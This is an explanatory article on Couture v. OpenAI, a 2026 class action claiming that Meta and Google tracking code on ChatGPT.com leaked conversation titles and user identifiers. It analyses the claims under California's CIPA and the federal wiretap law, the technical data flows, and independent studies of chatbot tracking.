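# Wiretap claims over tracking code on ChatGPT: Couture v. OpenAI under California and federal law

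## The lawsuit and the two wiretap laws behind it

*Couture v. OpenAI Global, LLC* is a proposed class action in the federal court for the Southern District of California, case number 3:26-cv-03000, before Judge Marilyn Huff. Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user who lives in San Diego, filed it on May 13, 2026. She alleges that OpenAI put tracking code from Meta and Google on ChatGPT.com, which let both companies learn what users were asking about and who they were. Many websites use the same code to measure traffic and target advertising, but Couture's lawyers argue that on a chatbot's website it works as a wiretap.

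Her main claims rest on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a state law from the landline era, and its federal counterpart, the wiretap provisions of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA).

### The parties and the four counts

The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which Couture's law firm, Bursor & Fisher, filed to open the case, describes her as a regular user of ChatGPT's website throughout 2025 and 2026 who typed in queries about her health, her finances and other private matters. She also had Facebook and Google accounts and used them in the same browser as ChatGPT. This matters because the alleged tracking relies on cookies, small files that let a company connect a browser to an account. The complaint quotes none of her queries and instead uses the example of a question about who won the Super Bowl in 2005.

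Couture sued only OpenAI Global, LLC, a Delaware company based in San Francisco, although the complaint discusses Meta and Google throughout. This makes the case harder to plead, because in her account Meta and Google were the outsiders listening in, while OpenAI was the company she was knowingly writing to. Her lawyers therefore have to show that OpenAI is liable for letting others listen or that it did the intercepting itself, and the complaint alleges both.

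| Count | Law | The accusation | Brought for |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ECPA, 18 U.S.C. 2511 | OpenAI intercepted users' messages or procured others to do it, then disclosed and used them | Nationwide class |
| II | CIPA, section 631 | OpenAI helped Meta and Google read messages in transit without users' consent | California subclass |
| III | CIPA, section 632 | Meta and Google eavesdropped on or recorded confidential communications through the code on OpenAI's site | California subclass |
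| IV | California Constitution and common law | OpenAI invaded users' privacy and intruded on their seclusion | Nationwide class |

The common-law half of the fourth count is intrusion upon seclusion, which does not require a wiretap. MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* describes the claim as available for highly offensive privacy violations.

In a class action, one plaintiff sues on behalf of many people with the same grievance, and the class remains "proposed" until a judge certifies it. Bursor & Fisher define the nationwide class in two slightly different ways. The complaint's opening paragraph includes all United States residents who entered queries on ChatGPT.com. The formal definition does not mention US residence and covers only people whose identifying information and ChatGPT communications went to third parties because they used the site, during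 a "class period" with no dates. The subclass consists of California residents who used the site while in California. The lawyers estimate millions of members and put the combined claims above $5 million, the threshold for bringing this kind of class action in federal court.

Parts of the complaint seem to come from earlier suits over tracking code on medical websites. The fourth count refers to "patients' private communications", and the third opens with a stray citation to California's medical confidentiality statute. At one point the complaint accuses OpenAI of selling data to "dozens of parties", although it names two recipients. None of this defeats a claim by itself, but it does show how standardized these suits have become.

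### From the first filings to the pending motion

Before Couture sued, David Noel brought a similar claim over a chatbot. On March 31, 2026, he sued the AI search company Perplexity, along with Meta and Google, in the Northern District of California. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital advertising, Noel alleged that trackers had sent Meta and Google complete and partial transcripts of his conversations, even in Perplexity's Incognito mode. He withdrew the suit on May 1. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let him do so without the judge's permission because no defendant had yet answered the complaint or asked for summary judgment. The withdrawal was "without prejudice", so he may file the same claims again. Couture alleges less than Noel did. According to her complaint, the data sent out was the subject of a query, as shown in the browser tab's title, and identifiers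 such as account cookies. That may be easier to prove than the leak of whole transcripts, but it gives OpenAI more room to argue that the wiretap laws do not cover it.

The closer forerunner is *Lim v. OpenAI Global LLC*, which Saje Lim, a California resident, filed in the Northern District on May 5, 2026 over the same code on the same website. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) described it as one of the first federal cases about the disclosure of what people submit to AI chatbots. Top Class Actions (2026), a site that tracks consumer suits, lists as Lim's counsel the same three Bursor & Fisher lawyers who appear on Couture's complaint, and the claims and classes also match. p4sc4l's *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, an essay generated with ChatGPT, reports a docket entry showing that Lim's suit was voluntarily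 dismissed without prejudice on May 13, the day Couture sued. The essay is a weak source, but the date fits with the same firm filing a near-identical case that day.

No public explanation for the switch has emerged. The switch put the dispute before a different judge, with a plaintiff who lives in the new district. Precedent from the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit governs both districts, but one trial judge's reading of the wiretap laws does not bind another.

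In July, OpenAI filed a motion to dismiss, asking the court to end the case and arguing that the complaint does not support a claim. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026), the company's main argument is that Couture consented by accepting its privacy policy. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user’s privacy suit* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for a hearing on October 5.

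Couture amended her complaint before Huff ruled. MLex's *Amended US claims filed against OpenAI over alleged wiretapping* (2026) reported the new version on August 5 and quoted its central accusation, which repeats the May text almost word for word. The amended complaint adds OpenAI's own publicity. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026), it cites a January report that calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" consulted by 40 million people a day, and a June report that 200 million people a month ask it about money. Couture alleges that OpenAI is pushing users to tell the chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend.

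The additions answer the July motion fairly directly. If OpenAI invites people to confide in ChatGPT, the company will have a harder time arguing that they should have expected Meta and Google to learn what they were asking about. The additions do not strengthen the technical side of the case, which depends on what the code sent, not on how OpenAI advertised.

Because an amended complaint replaces the original, OpenAI filed a new motion to dismiss on August 19. According to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026), OpenAI argues that the suit mislabels ubiquitous analytics and marketing tools as eavesdropping devices, and that Couture, who uses ChatGPT, Facebook and Google, agreed to the published terms of all three. OpenAI responded to the new material on health and money by saying that its policies allow it to send prompts on any subject to vendors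 and service providers. Huff tentatively set a hearing for November 2. As of early December 2026, no report of a ruling or of Couture's opposition brief has surfaced, and it is unclear whether the hearing took place.

### Two laws written for telephones

California enacted CIPA in 1967 to deal with telephone tapping. The statute opens by declaring that its purpose is to protect Californians' privacy against new devices and techniques "for the purpose of eavesdropping upon private communications". Part of section 631 refers to telegraph and telephone wires, but another part is much broader. It applies to anyone who, without the consent of all parties, reads or tries to learn the contents of "any message, report, or communication" in transit over "any wire, line, or cable".

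Courts have relied on that breadth to apply the law to the internet. Bursor & Fisher cite *Matera v. Google*, a 2016 decision in which a Northern District judge held that CIPA extends to new technologies and should be read broadly. They also cite *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation*, in which the Ninth Circuit in 2020 revived CIPA claims over Facebook's collection of people's browsing history. PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* notes that in August 2025 a federal jury found that Meta had violated CIPA by collecting health data through code inside Flo, a period-tracking app. Couture's lawyers can therefore point to earlier cases for the idea that a 1967 statute can apply to embedded tracking code, but they still have to show that it applies to this code and the data it sent.

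Federal law also came to cover text typed into a computer, but in two steps. Congress passed the original wiretap statute in 1968, as Title III of a crime bill, a year after the Supreme Court held in *Katz v. United States* that the Constitution restricts government eavesdropping on telephone calls. Title III set conditions for police wiretaps and outlawed most private ones. It protected only wire and spoken communications, and it defined interception as an "aural acquisition", meaning that someone or something had to pick up sound, so it did not cover typed text. In 1986 the ECPA added protection for electronic communications, which include transfers of writing and data, and widened the definition of interception to "aural or other acquisition". Without those amendments, Couture would have no federal wiretap claim. Lawyers still often call this part of the ECPA the Wiretap Act.

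Both laws are criminal statutes, but each also gives victims a civil claim, the federal law in 18 U.S.C. 2520 and California's in Penal Code section 637.2. Couture can therefore sue without a prior conviction or investigation. She must prove the same forbidden act that a prosecutor would, including the required state of mind, but only to the lower standard of a civil trial. Section 637.2 does not require actual damages, and both laws provide for fixed sums per plaintiff or violation, which is why lawyers will take on a case in which nobody has lost money.

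### One-party and all-party consent

The two laws differ most in whose permission makes listening lawful. Suppose Ana calls Ben, and Ben lets a colleague listen on another line without telling her. Federal law generally allows this under one-party consent, because Ben is part of the conversation and agreed to it. California generally requires all-party consent, which means everyone in the conversation must agree, so Ana would have to agree too.

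In Couture's case, the user is in Ana's position and OpenAI is in Ben's. Couture alleges that OpenAI chose to install the code, so OpenAI's consent is hardly in doubt. Under the ECPA, that consent would normally defeat her claim. She tries to avoid this result by invoking an exception in the statute, under which one-party consent is no defense if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Under CIPA, OpenAI's consent is not enough, so the dispute is over whether the users also consented.

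Consent is less of an obstacle for Couture's California claims, but she brings them only for people who live in California and used the site there. Her federal claim could cover users across the country, but it is the claim most at risk from her own allegations about OpenAI's role.

### What a motion to dismiss decides

On a motion to dismiss for failure to state a claim, under Rule 12(b)(6), the judge assesses the complaint without weighing evidence or hearing witnesses. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, reads them in the plaintiff's favor, and asks whether the law would then give her a remedy. Since the Supreme Court decided *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007 and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* in 2009, the facts must make the claim plausible, not merely conceivable, and legal labels do not count as facts.

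The complaint includes a capture of network traffic that shows the title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" being sent to Meta with cookies that identify a Facebook user. For the purposes of the motion, Huff would accept that this happened. She would not have to accept that it was a "wiretap", or that OpenAI acted in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong, because those are conclusions that the complaint has to support with facts.

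OpenAI's consent argument is harder to resolve at this stage because it depends on the company's policies and on whether Couture agreed to them. A judge may consider documents the complaint relies on, and sometimes others whose accuracy nobody can reasonably dispute, but may not use them to settle a factual dispute about what users saw or understood. OpenAI can win on consent now only if consent is clear from the complaint and those documents.

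Huff can rule on each count separately, and judges often let plaintiffs revise dismissed claims. If any count survives, that would not mean OpenAI had broken the law, but the case would move toward discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Couture's lawyers could then ask for OpenAI's contracts with Meta and Google, the settings it chose for their code, and its own records of what the code sent.

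## What the tracking code on ChatGPT.com is alleged to send

As an example, the complaint traces one question, "Who won the Superbowl in 2005?", from ChatGPT's text box to Meta and Google. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint reproduces recordings of network traffic from April 28, 2026, about two weeks before Couture sued, with timestamps in Eastern time. Someone at her lawyers' firm probably ran the test, since the firm has offices in New York and Couture is in San Diego, but the complaint does not identify the tester.

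### From the question to the browser tab

When a user opens ChatGPT.com, the browser sends OpenAI's server a GET request for the page, the standard message for fetching something from a website. The server sends back text and code, and the browser runs the code to display the chat window. The user types a question, the browser sends it to OpenAI, and a language model writes the answer.

OpenAI's system also gives each conversation a short title, which appears on the browser tab. In the example, the title was "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", which summarizes the user's question in different words. The complaint's statement that the question "becomes the header value" for the tab is therefore slightly inaccurate.

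In a LinkedIn post that PPC Land quoted, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, a managing director at the privacy association IAPP, said ChatGPT probably creates these titles with a second call to a language model that summarizes the user's opening prompt. He did not know whether OpenAI instructs that model to leave out health information and other sensitive details. If OpenAI does, a question about a medical condition might get a vaguer title than the Super Bowl question got. The complaint has no example that would show whether this happens.

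### How the title reaches Meta and Google

The Meta Pixel and Google Analytics are scripts, small programs that run inside a web page. If OpenAI includes them in its page, the visitor's browser downloads and runs them alongside OpenAI's own code. They can read parts of the page, including its title, and make the browser send this data directly to Meta or Google in a separate request that doesn't pass through OpenAI's servers.

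Bursor & Fisher allege that the code makes the browser "secretly and contemporaneously duplicate the communication" with the website. They write that the process is the same on every site that loads the code, and they describe a browser requesting a page, not a user sending a chat message. In the Super Bowl example, the recorded request included the title, which could not exist until OpenAI had received the question and summarized it. The recording therefore does not show an exact copy of the user's message on its way to OpenAI, which matters because the wiretap laws are concerned with messages in transit.

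Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues at Stony Brook University examined this step on other chatbot sites in *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They used a modified browser that logs what each script reads before it sends anything. Google Analytics usually read the page's title property directly, while Meta's script searched the page for its title element and copied the text. They did not run this test on ChatGPT because OpenAI had already removed the trackers, but Meta's script worked the same way on all five sites where they found it.

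The results also suggest that the timing varies. Of nine chatbot sites, six sent the title or the prompt to an outside company as soon as the user submitted a question. All nine sent a title when the user reopened an earlier conversation. These sites treat each conversation as a separate page, so opening one causes the trackers to report a page view that includes the title. If ChatGPT worked this way, a topic could have been sent when the user asked the question, or much later when she reopened the chat. The complaint alleges only that the transmission happens "in real time".

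Bekos and colleagues consider this kind of leak inadvertent. Website trackers collect page titles by default. On a shop's website, a title like "Men's Running Shoes" reveals little, but on a chatbot's website the title summarizes what someone asked. OpenAI may therefore have sent topics to Meta and Google without anyone deciding to. But the problem was avoidable. LeakyLM, a 2026 study by researchers at the Spanish institute IMDEA Networks, found that Anthropic had configured Meta's code on its own chatbot, Claude, to block conversation titles.

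### What each company allegedly received

The complaint uses "queries" and "query topics" interchangeably. One heading refers to disclosing "Query Topics", but the paragraph below it alleges that when users enter queries, OpenAI discloses "that information" to Meta. The recordings support only the narrower claim about topics, because they show a title but neither the full question nor any part of ChatGPT's answer.

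| Data | Alleged recipient | What it reveals | Support in the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation title | Meta and Google | The topic of the question | Recorded for both |
| c_user cookie | Meta | The user's Facebook ID, unencrypted | Recorded |
| fr cookie | Meta | An encrypted Facebook ID and a browser identifier | Recorded |
| _fbp cookie | Meta | An identifier for the browser | Alleged generally, but not listed with the Super Bowl title |
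| Hashed email address | Google | A code derived from the user's login address | Recorded |
| Secure-3PSID cookie | Google | The user's Google profile ID | Recorded |
| Conversation address and session ID | Google | Which chat and which visit | Recorded, according to PPC Land |

The request to Meta went to facebook.com/tr/, with "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" in a field labeled pmd[title]. The cookies went with it because a browser can attach a company's cookies to any request it sends to that company, even from another website. Meta can therefore recognize someone logged into Facebook in one tab while she uses ChatGPT in another.

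Of the three Meta cookies, c_user is present while a user is logged into Facebook. It lasts 90 days if they ticked the box to stay logged in, and otherwise disappears when the browser closes. The fr cookie can still identify them shortly after they log out. The _fbp cookie belongs to the website they are visiting, here ChatGPT.com, and can distinguish their browser from others even if they have no Facebook account.

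According to the complaint, anyone who has a Facebook ID can use it to find the person's profile and name. That matters less here than it would if OpenAI had sent the IDs to strangers, because Meta issued them and already knows whose they are. Meta allegedly learned which account went with which topic.

The browser also affects what the tracking code sends. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) ran their tests for *Tracking Conversations* in Chrome because it lacked the tracking protection in Safari and Firefox. The complaint does not name Couture's browser. If her browser withheld Facebook's cookies on other websites, Meta could have received her topics without her Facebook ID.

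The complaint attributes everything on the Google side to Google Analytics, mainly a tool for compiling statistics about a site's visitors. But PPC Land describes one of the recorded requests as a Google Ads conversion call. A conversion is an action that an advertiser wants to count, such as a purchase or a new account, so at least that request seems to have been for measuring advertising. The conversation title appeared in a field called "dt", short for document title.

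The complaint also describes at length what Google Analytics can do, including an optional feature called Google signals that connects visits to signed-in Google accounts across devices. It does not show which features OpenAI had turned on. The Secure-3PSID cookie does not show this either, because a browser signed into Google may attach the cookie to a request regardless of the website owner's settings.

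### Why a hashed email address can still identify someone

The complaint alleges that when someone creates a ChatGPT account or logs in with an email address, Google receives a "hashed" version of the address in a field marked "em".

Hashing uses a fixed rule to turn text into a code. A very simple rule would number the letters of the alphabet and add up the letters in a name, so "ana" becomes 1 + 14 + 1, or 16. Anyone who applies the rule to "ana" will get 16, but nobody can tell from 16 alone what the name was, because "cal" also adds up to 16. Real systems use much better rules, commonly SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code. The chance of two email addresses sharing a SHA-256 code is negligible.

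Bursor & Fisher write that Google "can decrypt the hashed email addresses it receives". That is wrong, because hashing, unlike encryption, has no key that reverses it. Google can instead hash the addresses it already has and look for a match. If Ana uses ana@example.com for both Google and ChatGPT, the two hashes will be identical, and Google can tell that the ChatGPT user is Ana.

The mistake does little damage to Couture's case, since Google could identify many users either way. But it does narrow the allegation, because the hash does not reveal an address that Google has never seen. Even then, Jazlan and colleagues explain, the same address produces the same hash on every website, so a company that receives that hash from two sites can tell that both visits came from the same person.

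The larger gap is that the original complaint does not allege that Couture had a ChatGPT account or logged in with an email address. If she used ChatGPT without logging in, this part of the data path would not apply to her.

### From the data to an advertisement

Meta sells advertisers access to groups of people. According to Meta's documentation, as quoted in the complaint, the Pixel helps a business find "people who have visited a specific page or taken a desired action". The business can advertise to those people again, using what Meta calls a Custom Audience, or have Meta find similar people, called a Lookalike Audience. Google offers a comparable service called remarketing. An advertiser can use these tools without seeing what a particular person typed.

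The complaint alleges that Meta and Google immediately view the data from ChatGPT, process it and add it to the datasets they use for targeting. The recordings cannot prove this because they show only what left the browser. Evidence of what happened next would have to come from Meta's and Google's records, or from OpenAI's settings and contracts. The complaint does not describe any ad that Couture received because of something she asked ChatGPT. Under California law, it may be enough that the two companies were able to use the data for themselves.

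### Independent measurements

Three research groups tested ChatGPT's website around the time of the lawsuit. All found data going to outside companies, but they disagree about what was sent and who received it.

Jazlan and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, tested 20 chatbots in a study dated April 2026. They created new accounts, submitted the prompt "pregnancy test near me" and recorded the traffic until each chatbot finished answering. Seventeen of the 20 shared information with at least one outside company.

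The LeakyLM researchers examined ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity using different types of account, with and without accepting cookies. They published their results in May.

Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbot sites from the eastern United States between May 6 and May 20, a period that includes the day Couture sued. They accepted cookies, asked about the weather and about finding a dentist, and moved between the two conversations. They found that 21 sites, including ChatGPT, sent conversation titles to trackers. Nine sites sent the user's exact prompt, but ChatGPT was not one of them.

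| Source | Topic sent to Meta | Topic sent to Google | Other data from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint's recordings | Yes | Yes | Account cookies and a hashed email address |
| Jazlan and colleagues | Not found | Not found | An identifier for the chat, sent to an outside company |
| LeakyLM | Not found | Yes | The conversation's web address, sent to Google |
| Bekos and colleagues | Yes | Not found | The user's email address, sent to Google |

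Each half of Couture's allegation about topics therefore has support from one independent study, but no study supports both. Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. Jazlan's team stopped recording when the answer was complete, and Bekos and colleagues point out that tests with a single prompt can miss titles that a site generates or sends later. The LeakyLM researchers saw that ChatGPT's settings permitted code from Facebook, TikTok and several other companies, although none of it ran during their tests. They suggest that whether the code runs might depend on the user's location or account type, or on which version of the site OpenAI shows that user.

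If they are right, OpenAI may not have sent the same data about every user. The LeakyLM researchers saw titles going to Google only for logged-in users of the free version, whether or not they had accepted cookies. Jazlan and colleagues found no conversation content or user identity reaching outside companies from ChatGPT's temporary chats.

None of the studies confirms the complaint's most personal allegation, that Meta received a topic together with a Facebook ID. Bekos and colleagues started each session in a browser with no stored cookies, so there was no logged-in Facebook account for Meta to recognize. They also found that the email address went to Google and the conversation title went to Meta, whereas the complaint's recordings show Google receiving both.

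Some publicity about these studies overstated the evidence on ChatGPT. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), which announced the LeakyLM results, grouped the four chatbots together and named Meta, Google and TikTok as sources of their trackers. On ChatGPT, the researchers had seen only Google Analytics running. In *LeakyLM*, a critique of the study, the blogger ndurner notes that Google received the addresses and titles of ChatGPT conversations but not their contents. By default, only the user who owns a conversation can open it from its address.

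The evidence also covers a short period. The complaint's recordings and the Stony Brook tests date from April and May 2026, and the other two studies appeared in the same months. Couture's claims go back to 2025, but it is still unproven that the site sent the same data then.

### OpenAI's description of its trackers, and their removal

MLex reported that OpenAI calls the code ordinary analytics and marketing technology. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues users consented because its terms and privacy policy warn that outside companies may receive details of how they use the chatbot, "including their prompts". That warning covers a broader disclosure than anyone has measured, since neither the complaint's recordings nor the three studies show ChatGPT sending a full prompt to Meta or Google. Press accounts of the August motion don't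 mention OpenAI denying that the code sent titles.

OpenAI updated its US privacy policy on April 30, 2026, shortly before the lawsuit and two days after the complaint's recordings. According to PPC Land, the new version disclosed for the first time that OpenAI shares user information with marketing partners for targeting on other companies' services. That wording came too late to inform the person who asked about the Super Bowl, or Couture when she used the site in 2025.

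The policy may also have been too vague to tell users what was happening. The LeakyLM researchers found that the four companies they studied, including OpenAI, disclosed using third-party cookies for analytics and advertising, but none clearly stated that advertising and tracking services would receive users' conversations. The companies used broad phrases such as "content you submit" and "business partners". Whether such notices amount to consent is a separate legal question.

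OpenAI later removed the trackers from the site. Bekos and colleagues had seen them collecting conversation titles in May. Before submitting their paper, which appeared in October, they confirmed that the trackers were gone, but they don't say when or why OpenAI removed them. The lawsuit may have prompted the removal. Perplexity had stopped using the Meta Pixel by April 3, three days after David Noel sued, and the LeakyLM researchers thought his suit was a possible reason.

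Removing the code does not undo anything it sent earlier. Browser tests also cannot detect every transfer, because a company can collect data on its own servers and forward it from there, out of view of users and researchers. The LeakyLM researchers found signs of this on Claude and Grok but did not report it for ChatGPT. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT send analytics data to an address on its own domain, with fields associated with the outside analytics companies Datadog and Statsig. They found no sign that Meta or Google received data that way.

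## Whether a query topic is the contents of a message taken in transit

A company can share data about its users without breaking either wiretap law. Under the ECPA and the reading clause of CIPA section 631, Couture has to show that Meta or Google obtained the contents of a message while it was in transit. ChatGPT's conversation titles probably count as contents. It is harder to show that they were obtained in transit, because OpenAI's system writes a title only after the user's question has arrived.

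### The wording of the two laws

The ECPA defines "intercept" in 18 U.S.C. 2510(4) as the "acquisition of the contents of any wire, electronic, or oral communication" by means of a device. Under section 2510(8), contents include "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning of that communication". Neither definition mentions timing. Courts relied on the ordinary meaning of "intercept" to require that the acquisition happen while the communication is in transit.

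CIPA's timing requirement is in its text. Section 631(a) covers anyone who reads a message without everyone's consent, or who tries to read it or learn its "contents or meaning". The reading or the attempt must happen "while the same is in transit", while the message is passing over a wire, line or cable, or while it "is being sent from, or received at any place within this state".

The Ninth Circuit gives "contents" the same meaning under both laws, so the same analysis applies to both of Couture's main claims. But the federal timing requirement concerns when someone acquired the contents, while California's concerns when someone read them or tried to learn them. The two laws may therefore give different results for software that copies data first and processes it later.

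### What counts as contents

The leading case is *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), in which Judge Sandra Ikuta wrote the opinion for a Ninth Circuit panel. Zynga made FarmVille, a game played inside Facebook. When a user clicked the game's icon, the browser sent Zynga a request with a "referer header", which contained the user's Facebook ID and the address of the page the user came from. The plaintiffs alleged that Zynga passed this information to advertisers, and that Facebook disclosed the same information when users clicked on ads.

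Ikuta ruled that none of this information was contents. She defined contents as the message a person intends to convey, as opposed to "record information" that sending it generates. Dictionary definitions supported her reading, and so did a companion statute on stored communications. That statute lets providers disclose customers' names, addresses and subscriber numbers in some circumstances but treats contents separately. She also pointed out that the 1968 definition had included the identity of the parties until Congress deleted those words in 1986. In her view, a Facebook ID works like a name and a web page's address like a street address.

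The plaintiffs objected that a page address can be very revealing. For example, if a gay user who had not come out clicked an ad while viewing a support group's page, the advertiser would learn which page it was. Ikuta was not persuaded, but she distinguished two other situations. The first was *In re Pharmatrak* (2003), in which the First Circuit found that software captured contents when it collected what visitors typed into forms on drug companies' websites, including their medical conditions. The second was the use of a search engine, where the address of the results page can include the search terms. Ikuta wrote that disclosing such an address could "under some circumstances" disclose contents. She did not need that remark to decide the case, so it does not bind other judges, but they have built on it.

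The Ninth Circuit returned to the subject in *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation* (Thomas 2020). The plaintiffs alleged that Facebook collected full page addresses, which identified the exact document a person opened on another company's website. Chief Judge Sidney Thomas distinguished these addresses from the ones in *Zynga* because they could reveal people's searches and interests. He drew this distinction in deciding whether people could reasonably expect privacy, and he expressly left open whether the plaintiffs had pleaded the other elements of a wiretap claim. The passage therefore does not settle what "contents" means, though plaintiffs often cite it as if it did.

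Trial judges have gone further. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered a claim against a company that treats eating disorders and had used the Meta Pixel on its website from 2019 to 2024. The company had installed the standard version, which reported the address of each page, how long a visitor stayed, which page she had come from and some of the buttons she clicked. The company promised on its website that communications with it were "100% confidential".

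Jane Doe, a Californian diagnosed with anorexia, visited the site in June 2022. The same day, she began seeing Facebook ads from the company and from other mental health services. Chhabria held that the page addresses and related data were contents as a matter of law. They showed that she had researched anorexia, looked at treatment options and locations, and at least clicked through to a self-assessment form.

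This is hard to reconcile with the support-group example in *Zynga*, because both addresses reveal a sensitive subject by showing what page someone was viewing. Chhabria relied on how much these addresses revealed, and he cited several earlier decisions that treated an address as contents if it identified a specific document, product or service. That approach favors Couture, but its support comes mostly from trial court rulings.

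### Applying the rule to ChatGPT's data

A question sent word for word would count as contents. A user who types "Who won the Superbowl in 2005?" into ChatGPT is telling the site what she wants to know, like the person who enters search terms in Ikuta's example. But the evidence so far shows ChatGPT sending titles, not full questions.

The title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" is probably contents too. Section 2510(8) covers "any information" about a message's meaning and does not require an exact copy. Someone who secretly opened a letter and wrote down "asks about her biopsy" would have learned more than record information. OpenAI could respond that its system generates titles automatically, which is how Ikuta described the data in the referer header. But that header contained an ID and an address, and an earlier case she cited concerned the start time and length of a telephone call. An outsider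 can learn from a title what someone asked, though how much depends on the conversation, and a title like "Quick Question" would reveal almost nothing.

The address of a ChatGPT conversation ends in a string of random characters, so it is probably record information. Couture could argue that the address leads to the conversation. The *Zynga* plaintiffs lost with a similar argument, that an advertiser could use a Facebook ID to look up someone's profile. Her argument would be weaker, because by default only the conversation's owner can open it from its address.

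Whether the hashed email address counts as contents is less clear. Bursor & Fisher include users' identities among the communications that OpenAI allegedly intercepted, but Ikuta wrote that nothing in the ECPA equates contents with personally identifiable information. Couture's best response is *Pharmatrak*, where the information people typed into forms included their email addresses. A ChatGPT user also types her address into a form, and Ikuta accepted *Pharmatrak* as correctly decided. But the people in *Pharmatrak* were giving a website details about themselves and their health, while someone logging in is only identifying her account. A judge would probably treat the hash as an identifier, though it would still be evidence of whose topic Google received.

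### When a message is in transit

The Ninth Circuit set the federal timing rule in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines, Inc.* (Boochever, 2002). Robert Konop, a pilot, criticized his employer on a password-protected website and decided who could log in. According to Quimbee's *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines, Inc.*, a summary for law students, the people he admitted included another pilot, Gene Wong. An airline executive used Wong's name to enter the site and read Konop's posts.

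Judge Robert Boochever held that the executive had not intercepted anything, because the posts were already stored on a server. Internet Library, a website about internet law, quotes the rule that to count as intercepted, a website "must be acquired during transmission, not while in electronic storage". The panel had at first held that the wiretap law also covered stored messages, but it withdrew that opinion. In a partial dissent, Judge Stephen Reinhardt objected that computers store electronic messages at several points along the way and move them between those points almost instantly, so the rule would leave hardly any time to intercept one. Boochever found the objection appealing but thought that Congress had considered and rejected it.

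Tracking code seems to fit within even this narrow window if it copies a message as the user sends it. In *Internet Tracking*, the websites people visited included Facebook features such as the "Like" button. According to Thomas, Facebook's code made the browser copy the referer header from its request for a page and send Facebook a separate but identical request. Facebook argued that it was a party to that second request.

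Appeals courts had disagreed about whether a company that secretly receives a copy of a request is an intended recipient. The Third Circuit had treated advertising companies as the intended recipients of the duplicate requests. The First Circuit had rejected that approach in *Pharmatrak*, and the Seventh Circuit had found an interception where a man set his employer's email to forward him a copy of every message. Thomas sided with the First and Seventh Circuits. He reasoned that if secret copying didn't count, the most common methods of intrusion would become lawful.

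The decision gives Couture limited support because it concerned who is a party to a message, not when interception occurs. In a footnote, Thomas distinguished *Konop* because it involved viewing a private website rather than duplicating requests, and he did not revise its timing rule. His reasoning also assumed that the duplicate matched the original, but ChatGPT's titles do not match users' questions.

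### Reading in transit: *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*

In October 2023, Doe sued Eating Recovery Center, alleging that it helped Meta read her communications. After gathering evidence, both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. On October 17, 2025, Chhabria ruled for Eating Recovery Center on the CIPA claim. He found that Meta had received contents of Doe's communications, but decided that it had not read them, or tried to read or learn them, while they were in transit. He reached the second conclusion "without a great deal of confidence" and called CIPA's language "a total mess".

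He described two approaches among trial judges. Some find it enough that an outsider captures a message when it is sent, or very nearly then. Others require the outsider to read the message while it is in transit. Judge Charles Breyer took the stricter view in *Torres v. Prudential Financial* in April 2025, where an outside company had captured communications and stored them on a server. Breyer found no violation because the company had not read the communications, or tried to, while they were in transit.

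Doe argued that she could meet even Breyer's test. Meta's representative had testified that the company filters page addresses before storing them, to remove information it does not want to keep, and Doe said this filtering counted as reading. Chhabria disagreed. He reasoned that reading requires some effort to understand a message, and he thought the filter was closer to sorting mail. He also found that the filtering happened too late to count as reading in transit. Both sides agreed that data was sent to Meta about 0.2 seconds after the visitor's action was sent to the website. Since the data was encrypted and split into packets, Meta had to receive and reassemble it before filtering. By then, the original message had reached Eating Recovery Center, and Chhabria defined transit as the trip from the sender to the intended recipient.

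He admitted that the result was strange, because Meta does effectively the same thing whether it receives the data a second before the website does or a second after.

Section 631 also forbids attempting "to learn" a message's contents in transit. Doe argued, picking up a question Chhabria had raised, that someone who captures a message to study it later may have begun that attempt while the message is still in transit. Chhabria thought this reading was plausible but rejected it, partly because section 632 already covers recording a confidential communication. If capturing a message were enough under section 631, he reasoned, section 632 would have no purpose for this kind of internet communication. Couture could reply that the overlap is only partial. Section 632 is limited to confidential communications, while section 631's reading clause is not, and section 632 would still apply to a recorder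 hidden in a room.

Chhabria's more important reason was the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. The California Supreme Court applies the rule even when a private person sues under a criminal statute, since the same wording also determines who can go to prison. State courts also narrowly read laws that impose punitive civil penalties, and CIPA allows $5,000 per violation. Chhabria noted that California had never updated section 631's language for the internet and had passed a separate consumer privacy law that addresses data sharing more clearly. He urged the legislature to start over. Lenity mattered mostly to the "attempt to learn" argument, because he considered "in transit" unambiguous. It is unclear whether Doe appealed.

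In the ruling, Chhabria quoted the statute's words about a message being "sent from, or received at" a place in California but did not analyze them separately. If they describe a different way to violate the law, Couture could argue that data copied as a message arrives is covered even if the message is no longer in transit. OpenAI would answer that the words "is being" still require the message to be read as it is sent or received.

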